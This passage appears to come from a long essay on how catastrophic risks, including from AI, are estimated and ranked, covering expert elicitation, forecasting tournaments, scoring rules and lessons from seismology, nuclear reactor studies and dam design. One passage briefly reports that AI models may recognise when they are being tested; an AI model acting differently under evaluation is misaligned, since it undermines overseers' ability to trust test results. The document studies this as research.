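In the one scenario with both human and simulated answers, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. These gaps grew because the method multiplies the factors together. In some cases, the increase in total risk was more than ten times as large with the human estimates as with the simulated ones.

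The human answers also had problems. One expert gave a value one-third of the baseline, apparently without considering it. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

Murray and colleagues found that the best AI models of October 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for fraudulent emails sent by amateurs. The estimated risk fell in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average even if the most likely number stays the same. In the example with 120 attackers, cutting the upper limit from 400 to 140 reduces the average from 163 to 120. Part of the estimated fall in these two scenarios therefore comes from the narrower ranges rather than from AI.

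The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. The calculations are more useful for finding where experts disagree and which step of an attack matters most. They also make mistakes easier to notice. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and no increase appears, the modelers have to look for the factor they misjudged, whereas a warning of "significantly" more damage could fit almost any outcome.

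The baseline comes fairly close to an actuarial estimate because cyber-attacks are common, but its data are poor because attackers rarely publicise failed attacks and victims often hide successful ones. The adjustment for AI is a set of opinions about what a test score implies for real crime, so it is not actuarial at all.

Ranking catastrophes this way is also difficult because, according to Murray and colleagues, the method probably underestimates total harm when a few extreme events cause most of it. They say their ranges describe uncertainty about the average harm, and they recommend modelling extreme events separately. They also left out a standard allowance for routes that nobody has listed, to keep the calculation simple, and their selection of scenarios favours attacks that have happened before.

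### Data that disappear and steps that interact

In September 2026, several of the same researchers contributed to a list of unsolved problems that drew on a workshop with 22 experts. Jackson and colleagues found faults in every kind of evidence that these models use. Test scores become uninformative once the best AI models approach full marks, and a developer may train a model to do well on a particular test. Some AI models may also recognise that they are being tested.

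Records of real incidents rarely show whether the attacker used AI. As AI becomes an ordinary tool, attacks without it will become uncommon, so researchers will lose the baseline they need to measure its effect. Experts alone can't make up for the missing data, because they base their opinions on the same tests and incidents.

The number of pairs of factors that might influence each other also grows quickly, from ten in a model with five factors to 45 in a model with ten. Most current models treat factors as independent, which is seldom justified. In SaferAI's method, for example, a higher chance of success doesn't increase the number of attackers, though easy money would surely attract more. As the earlier four-step chain showed, leaving out such a link can change a result by a factor of hundreds.

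Ordinary Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, so they are a poor fit for a contest in which attackers and defenders respond to each other. Because researchers haven't agreed on which type of diagram suits which risk, two teams studying the same danger may produce results that can't be compared.

### Pricing a written scenario

All these methods assume that someone has already thought of the catastrophe. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the main weakness of risk analysis for advanced AI. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Nobody can assign probabilities to the last group, so the paper proposes a procedure for making it smaller.

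Their model is an exercise that American insurers already carry out under a law on terrorism insurance. A 2024 form describes a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, made with 100 pounds of TNT and radioactive caesium-137, which a light wind carries north-east across the city. Each insurer has to estimate what it would pay for damaged buildings, lost business and injured workers.

Carpenter and colleagues want teams to write equally detailed stories about AI. Insurance underwriters, who decide what to charge for a risk, would then give each story a probability and a loss, and officials would combine the results. The teams would repeat this regularly and use what the underwriters learned to improve the stories. The proposal keeps the writers separate from the underwriters, which seems wise because a vivid description can make an event feel more likely.

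The exercise in Atlanta, however, requires only an estimate of the loss. Underwriters are well placed to make one because they know which buildings they insure and what repairs cost. They have no comparable records for estimating the probability that someone will set off such a bomb, and even less evidence for the probability that an AI system will do something unprecedented.

The chance of that bomb going off at that corner on that day is practically zero. To price such a detailed story, an underwriter has to treat it as one example of a class of similar attacks, such as radioactive bombs in American cities, and estimate the chance of the whole class. Two underwriters who imagine different classes could give very different estimates even if they agree on how likely each kind of attack is.

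Carpenter and colleagues accept that the procedure can't remove the deepest uncertainty. The procedure would probably produce better lists of catastrophes and better estimates of their cost. But an insurer's involvement would not make the probabilities actuarial, though readers might easily assume it did.

### Asking experts for the answer

The quickest method is to ask people for the probability of the catastrophe itself. The most thorough attempt for extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 and which supplied the Lancet Commission's forecasts for AI. Over several months, specialists and superforecasters made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor report these probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100:

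| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of eight, and the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts spans a factor of 48. The organisers reported that few people changed their minds, despite rewards for persuading others. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to broader differences in worldview.

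Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' explanations and found speculation instead of quantitative models. Some participants imagined an AI that cooled the planet to make computers run faster, while others imagined one that looked for resources in space and left people alone. If Narayanan and Kapoor had to trust one group, they would choose the superforecasters, because research on other subjects has found that trained forecasters do better than specialists. They also warn that the published medians may influence later forecasts, so a future panel that agrees on about 0.4% may only be repeating this one.

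A more recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covers a wider range of harms. In late 2025, the researchers asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, so the experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and answered again, over three rounds. Assuming governments and companies carried on as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Assuming practical safety measures, only five risks stayed above 10%, but all 24 stayed above 5%.

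These figures are not directly comparable with the tournament's, which look much less alarming, because the two describe different events. In the survey, a catastrophe could be a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or a severe but unquantifiable harm to society, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. A paper submitted to the United Nations used a threshold ten times as high for deaths (10 million) and a hundred times as high for damage ($10 trillion). The survey's experts may also have had different kinds of harm in mind when they answered the same question.

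Some of the 24 risks also overlap, such as "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If each risk independently had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71%, even with the safety measures. Probably few of the experts believed that, but nobody can calculate the combined probability from their separate answers.

The panel's highest figure was for dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval shows how far the panel's average might move if the researchers had recruited another similar group of people, not where the true risk probably lies. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief, not as frequencies. Asking another thousand experts would narrow the interval but would not add any recorded catastrophes, so neither this survey nor the tournament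 produced an actuarial estimate.

### Sixty-seven published claims

Beard, Rowe and Fox compared methods of this kind by collecting 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 hazards. They judged each method on its rigour, its treatment of uncertainty, how easily a small research group could use it, and how useful its results were for policy.

Beard and colleagues found no method that was best for everything. The easiest to use include the "doomsday argument", which estimates how long humanity will last by assuming that we live at a typical point in its history. One version gives less than a 2.5% chance of extinction within 5,100 years, while another gives a 20% chance within a century. Beard and colleagues rated such arguments very low on every criterion except ease of use. They wanted researchers to use the Delphi method and other structured ways of questioning experts more.

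The same method can produce very different results. Two published estimates of the risk that research on modified influenza viruses would cause a pandemic differed by a factor of more than 10 million, although both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape control. An author may also have a reason to prefer a particular answer. One author who estimated the risk of nuclear war deliberately used evidence that would keep them from seeming "alarmist".

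Beard and colleagues also found that people who study these risks often quote poor estimates when better ones exist. Anyone copying a probability into a ranking should therefore first check the method behind it, especially if many others have copied it.

### Should governments use numbers like these?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI, though they don't object to such forecasts as research. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can examine. For instance, stopping companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download harms everyone who would have benefited. An expert estimate of 3% does not justify that harm unless the experts can explain how they arrived at it.

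They see only three possible sources for such a probability. The first is similar past cases, which insurers use, but none are close enough to extinction from AI. The second is a physical theory, which astronomers use, but there is no such theory of how technology and governments will develop. The third is personal judgement, but a good record of forecasting elections would not show that someone can judge the risk of extinction. They also suspect that the forecasts are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it and to take up forecasting.

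Numbers can then mislead people who don't know how weak the basis for them is. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

Defenders of forecasting reply that someone who calls a risk "negligible" without giving a number is still making a forecast, but one that others can interpret in many ways. Stating probabilities makes it easier to see where people disagree and to hold them to what they said.

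Suppose Anna puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10%. She also sees an 80% chance that an AI-assisted attack will shut down a national power grid within five years, and says that such an attack would raise her figure to 11%. To be consistent, her figure should fall to (10% − 0.8 × 11%) ÷ 0.2, or 6%, if five years pass without one. Ben, who gives the attack only a 1% chance, would learn much more than Anna from seeing it happen. Although nobody can check their forecasts of extinction, everyone will be able to see who was right about the power grid.

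This reply makes a convincing case for publishing probabilities along with the reasoning behind them, but it doesn't show that the 10% is accurate enough to justify a costly law. Anna could be right about the power grid and still be wrong by a factor of a thousand about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasts of nearer events and praise the tournament for publishing its participants' reasons, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

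They advise choosing policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. That is sensible for cheap measures, but a policy should also be adequate if the risk is high. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. This is itself a judgement about probabilities, and it needs as much justification as the forecasts they criticise.

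How much the dispute matters depends on the decision. For a measure that is worthwhile at any probability above 1 in 25,000, like the one at the start, the choice between 3% and 0.38% makes no difference, because both are far above that threshold. The forecasters could still all be too high by a factor of 100 or more, and neither median can settle whether they are. For a measure that is worthwhile only above 1%, the answer depends on which panel is used. An official who adopts it because of the 3% estimate should be ready to explain why the AI experts' guess deserved more trust than the superforecasters'.

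## Checking the method where outcomes are known

People usually trust one forecaster over another because of a better record. Nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, and a ranking of smaller catastrophes is nearly as hard to check. Suppose one analyst gives catastrophe A an annual chance of 1 in 1,000 and catastrophe B an annual chance of 1 in 10,000, while a rival reverses the two figures. If B happened first, the result would favour the rival by ten to one. But both sets of figures imply an average wait of about 900 years for A or B, and until one happens, the analysts' records can't show which of them is more accurate.

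### A hundred million forecasts

Scoring rules measure how well forecasts match outcomes. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance to an event that doesn't happen loses 0.0001 under the Brier score and about 0.01 under the logarithmic score. So a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million usually loses very little.

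Narayanan and Kapoor work out what this does to a forecaster's record in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They imagine two forecasters who answer questions about events whose true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%. How many forecasts would it take to have a 95% chance that the better forecaster has the better score? Under the logarithmic score, the reasoning is roughly this:

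- The two differ on only 1% of the questions, those with a true probability below 1%.
- On those questions the better forecaster gains something like 0.01 each, or 0.0001 averaged over all the questions.
- Luck moves the score on a single question by about 0.3.
- The effect of luck on the average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. After a hundred million questions it is about 0.00003, which is safely smaller than the gain.

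Under the Brier score the gain is smaller still, and the answer is about a trillion.

These figures are orders of magnitude. Keeping the constants that the calculation drops raises the hundred million to about 2 billion. The calculation also assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects each separately. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either score. About 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%.

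So Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the overestimate is "simply empirically undetectable" seems too strong. But the smaller number doesn't help with catastrophes, because someone would have to find 1,000 independent events that rare, wait for the outcomes, and then argue that skill at predicting them carries over to pandemics or AI. It would take tens of thousands of such events to distinguish a forecaster who never goes below 1 in 10,000 from one who correctly says one in a million.

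Underestimating a rare risk can lower a forecaster's score far more than overestimating it. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it one in a million, their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −13.8. The second forecaster would need about 920 similar forecasts in which nothing happened to make up the difference. A forecaster who gave it zero could never recover. Someone who can't decide between 1% and one in a million does best, on average, by reporting the mean of the two, about 0.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this pushes published estimates of extinction risk upwards.

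One way to avoid the wait is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. It did as well as ordinary scoring when researchers tried it on the effects of Covid-19 policies. But forecasters who all share a mistake will still score well, because they will predict each other accurately.

### Smaller events and near misses

Nobody can check the whole ranking against outcomes, but some steps in its pathways will happen or fail to happen within a few years. The analyst could record which of two steps is more likely to come first, such as "a model breaks into a network that a human team is defending" or "a laboratory trial finds that AI doubles beginners' success". Each answer can then be scored right or wrong. An analyst who is right 70% of the time would need about 40 independent pairs for an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% significance level, that they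 do better than chance.

The steps need clear definitions, or the marking will be as doubtful as the ranking. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, more than 1,300 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had together put the chance of machines matching human intelligence before 2040 at 96%. The question defined this by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little for policy.

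Near misses allow another check. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, describes using a reactor risk study to judge how serious real faults were. If an inspector finds that an emergency pump has been out of order for months, engineers can model the plant without the pump and calculate how much the risk rose. Over many faults, they can also check whether plants come closest to disaster by the routes the study ranked highest.

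The remaining option is to look at other fields where people reasoned from mechanisms about events too rare to estimate from past frequency, and later learned how accurate they were.

### Young plates and fast plates

In a subduction zone, one of the plates that form the Earth's surface slides beneath another. The two can lock together for centuries and then slip, which causes the largest earthquakes on record. By the 1970s seismologists knew that some zones had produced far larger earthquakes than others and wanted to know why.

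Ruff and Kanamori's *Seismicity and the subduction process* (1980) compared the largest characteristic earthquake in each subduction zone with several physical features. Zones that combined a young sinking plate with fast convergence tended to have larger earthquakes. A plausible mechanism was that young plate is light and buoyant, so it resists sinking and sticks more tightly to the plate above. A later summary, *Seismic coupling and uncoupling at subduction zones*, ranked the zones with young, fast plates highest and described those with old, slow plates as relatively free of large earthquakes.

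Ruff and Kanamori fitted a regression to recorded earthquakes, so this ranking isn't based purely on judgement. But the record was short, and the mechanism made it reasonable to apply the result to zones where no very large earthquake had happened yet.

The relation had an early success with the 1983 earthquake off the west coast of northern Japan, where a plate about 20 million years old was converging at 1.1 centimetres a year. *The 1983 Akita-Oki earthquake* reported that the relation gave a magnitude of 8.0 for those values. The actual magnitude was 7.8, but seismologists did the calculation after the earthquake.

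On 26 December 2004 a fault about 1,200 kilometres long ruptured off Sumatra, and the tsunami devastated coasts as far away as Sri Lanka and India. Stein and Okal (2007), in *Ultralong Period Seismic Study of the December 2004 Indian Ocean Earthquake*, put the magnitude at 9.3. The relation implied a much smaller earthquake, because the plate there is old and the convergence slow. According to the Caltech Tectonics Observatory, these were two of the three main arguments against a very large earthquake in the region. The third, that giant earthquakes need a zone without scattered islands, was also wrong.

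The ranking mattered because Stein and Okal consider an ocean-wide tsunami unlikely from an earthquake below magnitude 8.5 and the danger extreme from about magnitude 9. Anyone who believed Sumatra couldn't produce a magnitude 9 earthquake had a reason not to worry about a tsunami reaching Sri Lanka.

The magnitude 9 earthquake off Japan in 2011 was further evidence against the relation. The sinking plate there is fast, which raises the predicted magnitude, but very old, which lowers it, so the relation gave no reason to rank the region near the top. Two of the largest earthquakes ever recorded had now struck zones with old plates within seven years of each other.

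By then some seismologists already doubted that there was much order to find. Swafford, Stein and Okal (2006), in *Is Much of Where Giant Trench Earthquakes Occur Simply a Sampling Bias?*, reported that much of the correlation vanished with newer data. A calculation with invented figures shows how a short record could have created the correlation. Suppose 20 zones are equally dangerous, and each has a giant earthquake every 500 years on average. In a century of records, each zone has an 82% chance of showing none. About four zones would look dangerous and the rest safe, and anyone who compared enough physical features could probably find one that those four had in common.

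Part of the order survived. *The proportionality between relative plate velocity and seismicity in subduction zones* compared 117 sections of subduction zones over the past century and found that earthquakes above magnitude 4.5, which are common enough to count, were more frequent where the plates moved faster. But Berryman, Wallace and colleagues (2015), who compiled a worldwide description of subduction faults for risk models, accepted that the historical period was too short to establish how often giant earthquakes occur or how large they can get.

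### The reactor study and Three Mile Island

In the early 1970s the United States was building nuclear power stations but had no record of large accidents from which to calculate their risk. For the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen Report, engineers estimated the risk from the mechanisms of possible accidents, which they traced with the event trees and fault trees described earlier. They put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

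The Commission then asked seven specialists with a wide range of views on nuclear safety to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that its margins of error were "greatly understated".

They had found mistakes in both directions. The study may have overstated the risk because it ignored people's ability to improvise during an accident and often used the cautious assumptions that regulators prefer. It may also have understated the risk because it dealt poorly with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several systems at once. Two pumps that each fail 1% of the time will both fail 1 time in 10,000 if their failures are independent. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from something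 that stops both, such as a flood, they will both fail about 1 time in 900.

Harold Lewis, who led the review, said on television that he thought Norman Rasmussen, the study's director, agreed about the uncertainty (The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, *Nuclear Reactors*). *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, Science Applications, Inc.'s defence of the study, argued that its average was probably 12 times too high, but that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. In a statement quoted by WISE International, an anti-nuclear organisation, the Commission said it did "not regard as reliable" the overall estimate of risk.

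Lewis and colleagues thought better of the order. The study had concluded that three kinds of fault contributed heavily to the risk:

- transients, which are disturbances such as the loss of the normal water supply;
- small leaks of cooling water;
- human error.

The reviewers complained that neither the Commission's research nor its regulation gave these enough attention.

Six months later, in March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The accident combined all three causes that the study had emphasised.

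That is a success for the study, though it is only one accident, and three such broad categories would cover many accidents. The bottom of its ranking looks weaker. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that fires and earthquakes contributed as little as the study claimed. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had already damaged several safety systems, and the staff had to improvise to keep the reactor cool. In 2011 an earthquake off Japan caused a tsunami that cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The study covered American plants, so Fukushima doesn't refute it, but the tsunami was the kind of common cause that the reviewers thought the study had handled badly.

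Three Mile Island is weaker evidence of the level of risk. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, a hundred reactors would have had a 1.7% chance of a core melt in the three and a half years between the study and the accident. Fewer than a hundred were running, so the implied chance was even lower. This suggests that the estimate was too low. But a single event is consistent with any expected number from about 0.025 to 5.6, a more than 200-fold range, and including the years before 1975, which had no such accident, would make the accident slightly less surprising.

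Lewis and colleagues still called the method sound and wanted the Commission to use it more. One of the seven, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone had established. Where data were lacking, the group recommended using the trees to find out how accidents could unfold and stating the limits of knowledge. They said analysts should not be pressed to put numbers on what nobody could quantify, though they made an exception for bounds.

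### The most rain that could fall

Dam design provides a long test of physical bounds. For more than 75 years, American engineers have built dams and nuclear plants to withstand the *probable maximum precipitation* (PMP), in theory the greatest depth of rain physically possible over a given area in a given time. The United States has more than 16,000 dams whose failure would probably kill people.

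The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) describes how meteorologists estimate it:

1. They collect the most extreme storms on record.
2. They decide where else each storm could have happened, which they call transposition.
3. They scale up the rain to what would have fallen if the air had held as much moisture as it ever does there.
4. They adjust for mountains and differences in climate between the two places.

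The third step uses a simple formula:

maximum rain = observed rain × (maximum moisture ÷ moisture in the storm)

If a storm dropped 500 millimetres of rain from air holding 50 millimetres of water, and the air there can hold 60, the estimate is 500 × 60 ÷ 50, or 600 millimetres.

Every step involves judgement. In July 1942, a storm at Smethport in Pennsylvania dropped 780 millimetres of rain in four and a half hours, according to a measurement made with a mason jar. For much of the eastern United States, the estimated maximum depends heavily on whether meteorologists think this storm could have happened there. The official guidance treated the storm as possible over a range of about 1,000 miles, from Alabama to New York State, but not across the Appalachians. The National Academies called that decision plausible but found no compelling scientific argument for it.

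The formula is also doubtful because it assumes that rain increases in proportion to moisture. Recent research suggests that moisture also strengthens the storm, so rainfall in the heaviest single hours increases 1.5 to 2 times as much as the moisture does. If the example above were a one-hour storm, 20% more moisture would bring 650 to 700 millimetres, not 600.

Real storms have exceeded the estimates. *Hurricane Harvey Highlights* found from radar and rain-gauge data that some of Harvey's 72-hour rainfall near Houston in 2017 was above the official maximum. Either the estimates were too low or rainfall has no true maximum. The National Academies concluded that nobody has made a compelling case, from physics or statistics, that rainfall has an upper limit.

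They proposed redefining PMP as a depth of rain with "an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded" in a specified climate. This lets the value change as the climate warms and requires people to state how much risk they accept, whereas the old definition implied no risk. By rough estimates, the current values have annual chances of being exceeded that range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million, so the risk under the single standard engineers had been applying may have differed a thousandfold. About two of the 16,000 dams would fail catastrophically every year at the higher rate, compared with one in about 600 years at the lower rate.

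The probability will be hard to estimate because rainfall records cover only 10 to 100 years, and these storms occur once in 10,000 years or less often. The National Academies want to simulate enough years of weather to count these storms, and expect suitable models within a decade. Those models will also need testing. Australia has a less ambitious approach. It has attached a probability to its PMP estimates since 1987, reasoning that real storms could conceivably exceed them.

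Yet the old standard has worked. The National Academies describe failures caused by floods larger than a dam was designed to handle as exceedingly rare. A physically incorrect limit can still keep dams safe if it is high enough and builders add a margin. An earlier review in 1994 found many of the same flaws but recommended no immediate widespread change, partly because no alternative was clearly better. Engineers could judge the standard because they had thousands of dams to observe, but no comparable set of cases exists for testing a limit for extinction.

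### Judgement against formulas

Psychologists have compared judgement with calculation far more often than seismologists or engineers have. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book on how best to predict what people will do, such as whether a patient will recover. In *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, Grove credits Meehl with making this question central to applied psychology.

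Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, define the two methods by how people combine the facts. A clinician considers them informally, perhaps with colleagues. A mechanical method puts them into an equation or a table that gives the same answer whoever uses it. (Psychologists also call such methods "actuarial", but the word there means only that a fixed rule does the combining.)

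Grove and colleagues' *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) combined the results of 136 studies comparing formulas with clinicians' judgment. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equal. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces a summary with a slightly lower figure for the clinicians, who did better in no more than 5% of the studies.

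Neither the kind of task nor the judges' experience changed the overall result. Clinicians did relatively worse when they had information from an interview. This may be because a conversation leaves a vivid impression, as a well-told scenario does, and people give that impression too much weight.

Someone ranking catastrophes should settle the rule for combining the evidence before looking at the result. An analyst who scores twenty pathways and then moves one up because it feels more dangerous is doing what the clinicians did. The dominance rule described earlier and a fixed policy of excluding any pathway that breaks a law of physics are both mechanical, because they are settled in advance.

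The studies don't show which formula to use for catastrophes. Researchers could set the weights in a formula for predicting relapse, and test its predictions, because they knew which of many patients had relapsed. Without outcomes, somebody has to choose the weights in a formula for catastrophes. The formula will treat every pathway consistently, which is useful, but it may be consistently wrong. The studies also leave a role for experts. Clinicians often supplied the observations that went into the formula, and somebody still has to decide whether a pathogen could spread through the air.

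### How far four fields can go

The ranking held best for the main causes of reactor accidents, though the stated error ranges for the probabilities were far too narrow. For giant earthquakes, both the ranking and the estimated level were wrong. For rainfall, the proposed limit was not a true upper bound, and there was no ranking to test. Where researchers could check expert judgement, it usually did no better than a formula and often did worse.

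Only the reactor study clearly shows mechanisms giving a good order but poor numbers. Ranking by mechanism may have worked better for reactors than for earthquakes because people could observe more of what they were ranking. Engineers had designed the reactors, knew which parts depended on which, and had records of valves and pumps failing. Seismologists couldn't see the faults they were ranking, and had inferred the order partly from a handful of giant earthquakes. If this explanation is right, a ranking deserves more trust when people can observe the individual steps of its pathways, even if nobody has seen the whole catastrophe, though one success and one failure are weak evidence for such a rule. Under this rule, a break-in at a computer network would be closer to the reactors, and an AI takeover would be closer to the Sumatra earthquake.

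The numerical claims look less reliable than the rankings, since the stated maximum or margin of error was wrong in all three physical cases. But even if such claims failed in only 37% of fields, there would be a 5% chance of finding failures in all three of three randomly chosen fields. These three were also far from a random choice. Governments commission reviews of methods that people already doubt, and seismologists wrote about the Sumatra earthquake because it surprised them. A relation that kept working would have attracted much less attention, so the true failure rate could be a good deal lower than these examples suggest.

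The four fields also differ from the catastrophes in ways that probably make the method look more reliable than it would be for catastrophes. A terrorist might choose the weakest point in a defence, which tectonic plates and storms don't do. The reactors of 1979 were much like those the engineers had studied four years earlier, while AI models have changed greatly in less time. In all four fields, people eventually discovered that the experts had been wrong, but a mistaken ranking of extinction risks could go uncorrected for centuries because none of the events on it had happened.

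## Matching the ranking to decisions and publishing it

How much damage a mistaken ranking does depends on what people use it for. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, describe three purposes for claims about the probability of a catastrophe:

- prediction, when someone needs the probability itself, for instance to compare the costs and benefits of a measure;
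- prioritisation, when it may be enough to know which of two catastrophes is more likely;
- coordination, when people need a claim that enough of them accept to start working together.

They suggest that an order might be enough for a policymaker setting priorities, whereas an insurer might need an accurate probability.

Estimates often need the least accuracy when they are used for coordination. In 2011 the cryptographer Martin Hellman put the risk of a nuclear war in the next century at 10%. According to Rowe and Beard, he drew on the low end of his earlier estimate for a single route to war because he assumed more people would agree on a low figure than on one closer to the true risk. That may be a good way to start a campaign, but anyone who copies the 10% into a budget is treating a number chosen for agreement as a prediction.

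### Choosing what to study and where to intervene

The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks any figure for p(doom) is a wild guess, but that doom from AI is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", Axios reports. His comparison ranks the two risks without giving either a probability. It could settle a choice between two research grants if both projects were equally promising and both catastrophes equally bad.

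The most likely catastrophe isn't always the best one to study, because research is most useful when its result could change what people do. Another count of nuclear warheads would probably change very little, even if nuclear war ranks first. A study of whether mirror life could survive outside a laboratory might move mirror life up or down the ranking by several places. A funder should therefore look at the strength of the evidence as well as the rank.

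The description of a pathway is more useful than its rank for finding where to intervene. One of Walsh's scenarios is a virus designed by AI. He mentions an experiment, which Free Press Journal summarises, in which Stanford researchers used an AI model to design 16 new viruses and had a mail-order laboratory make them for a couple of hundred thousand dollars. If such a laboratory checked its orders, it could stop an attacker who depended on it. The check would also work against people who design viruses without AI, so it might be worth having wherever the AI pathway ranks.

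A high-ranked pathway may also have no step that anyone can block cheaply. Suppose one pathway has a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the best measure against it would cut that chance by a tenth. Another has a 0.1% chance, and a measure would cut it by half. The first measure lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.03 percentage points and the second by 0.05. If the measures cost the same and the catastrophes would be equally harmful, the second measure is the better choice, although its pathway is only a third as likely.

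### A measure that costs $10 billion a year

Cost-benefit analysis relies on break-even probabilities, like the earlier 1 in 25,000 for a $1 billion measure. Suppose another measure costs $10 billion a year and halves the annual chance of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion, which is roughly what the world economy produces in a year. If p is the annual probability without the measure, the expected saving is

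0.5 × p × $100 trillion = p × $50 trillion

The measure pays for itself only if it saves an average of more than $10 billion a year, so p has to be above 1 in 5,000. It saves an average of $50 billion a year, five times its cost, if p is 1 in 1,000, but only $500 million, a twentieth of its cost, if p is 1 in 100,000.

The break-even point also depends on how much of the risk the measure removes. If it removes only 5%, p has to be above 1 in 500. An official who has a ranking but no probabilities therefore still has to judge how likely the catastrophe is and how much the measure would reduce the risk.

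An upper bound on a catastrophe's rate is sometimes enough to make a decision. If supereruptions happen at most once every 15,000 years, and each would cost $100 trillion, halving that risk saves at most $3.3 billion a year. The official can reject a measure that costs $10 billion a year without knowing the true rate. Nobody has a comparable bound for a catastrophe caused by AI, so the official has to judge whether its annual probability is above or below 1 in 5,000.

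*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) attempts this kind of analysis for all human-made extinction risks together. It finds that halving these risks from 2026 to 2125 would have a substantial benefit across a range of risk levels that the researchers consider plausible. They based the range partly on expert opinions because there is no record of frequencies.

The study also borrows two estimates that can't both be right. One source puts the annual chance of extinction by an asteroid or comet at about 1 in 100 million, while another puts the upper limit for all natural extinction risks combined at about 1 in a billion. The researchers acknowledge the conflict and treat the total as roughly 1 in a billion, give or take a factor of ten. That may be good enough for their purpose, since they assume that the human-made risks are larger.

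The value placed on the future can matter as much as the probability. The study's main calculation counts a life year in the distant future as much as one today, though it also tests other assumptions. At a discount rate of 3% a year, which is common in policy analysis, a $100 trillion loss in 100 years counts as about $5.2 trillion now. If a government spent $10 billion today to halve the risk in that single year, discounting would raise the break-even probability from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 260.

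### A policy that pays $1 billion

If a policy pays $1 billion when a catastrophe happens, the insurer's expected loss is $10 million a year at an annual probability of 1 in 100 and $100,000 a year at 1 in 10,000, though the catastrophe may rank first in both cases.

An insurer who thinks rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are equally likely could average them, which gives an expected loss of about $5 million. This would be half the right amount if the higher rate were true, and 50 times the right amount if the lower one were. The insurer might add a loading, an extra charge for uncertainty, and ask for $10 million or more. Customers who believe in the lower rate would then refuse to buy. The remaining customers would tend to be those who think the risk is high, and some of them may know something the insurer doesn't.

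The insurer must also hold enough capital to pay large claims. Under the European Union's Solvency II rules, insurers must be able to withstand a loss so large that it would occur only once in 200 years, which leaves a 0.5% chance of failure in any one year (Trust, Saye and colleagues, *Planetary Solvency*, 2025).

Suppose the insurer had sold only the $1 billion policy. If the catastrophe had a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, the insurer would need the whole $1 billion in capital, because the standard lets it ignore only losses rarer than 1 in 200. At 1 in 10,000, the 1-in-200 loss would be zero, so this calculation would require no capital for the policy. A real insurer applies the standard to the total across its many policies, but a sufficiently rare catastrophe can still have almost no effect on the capital required.

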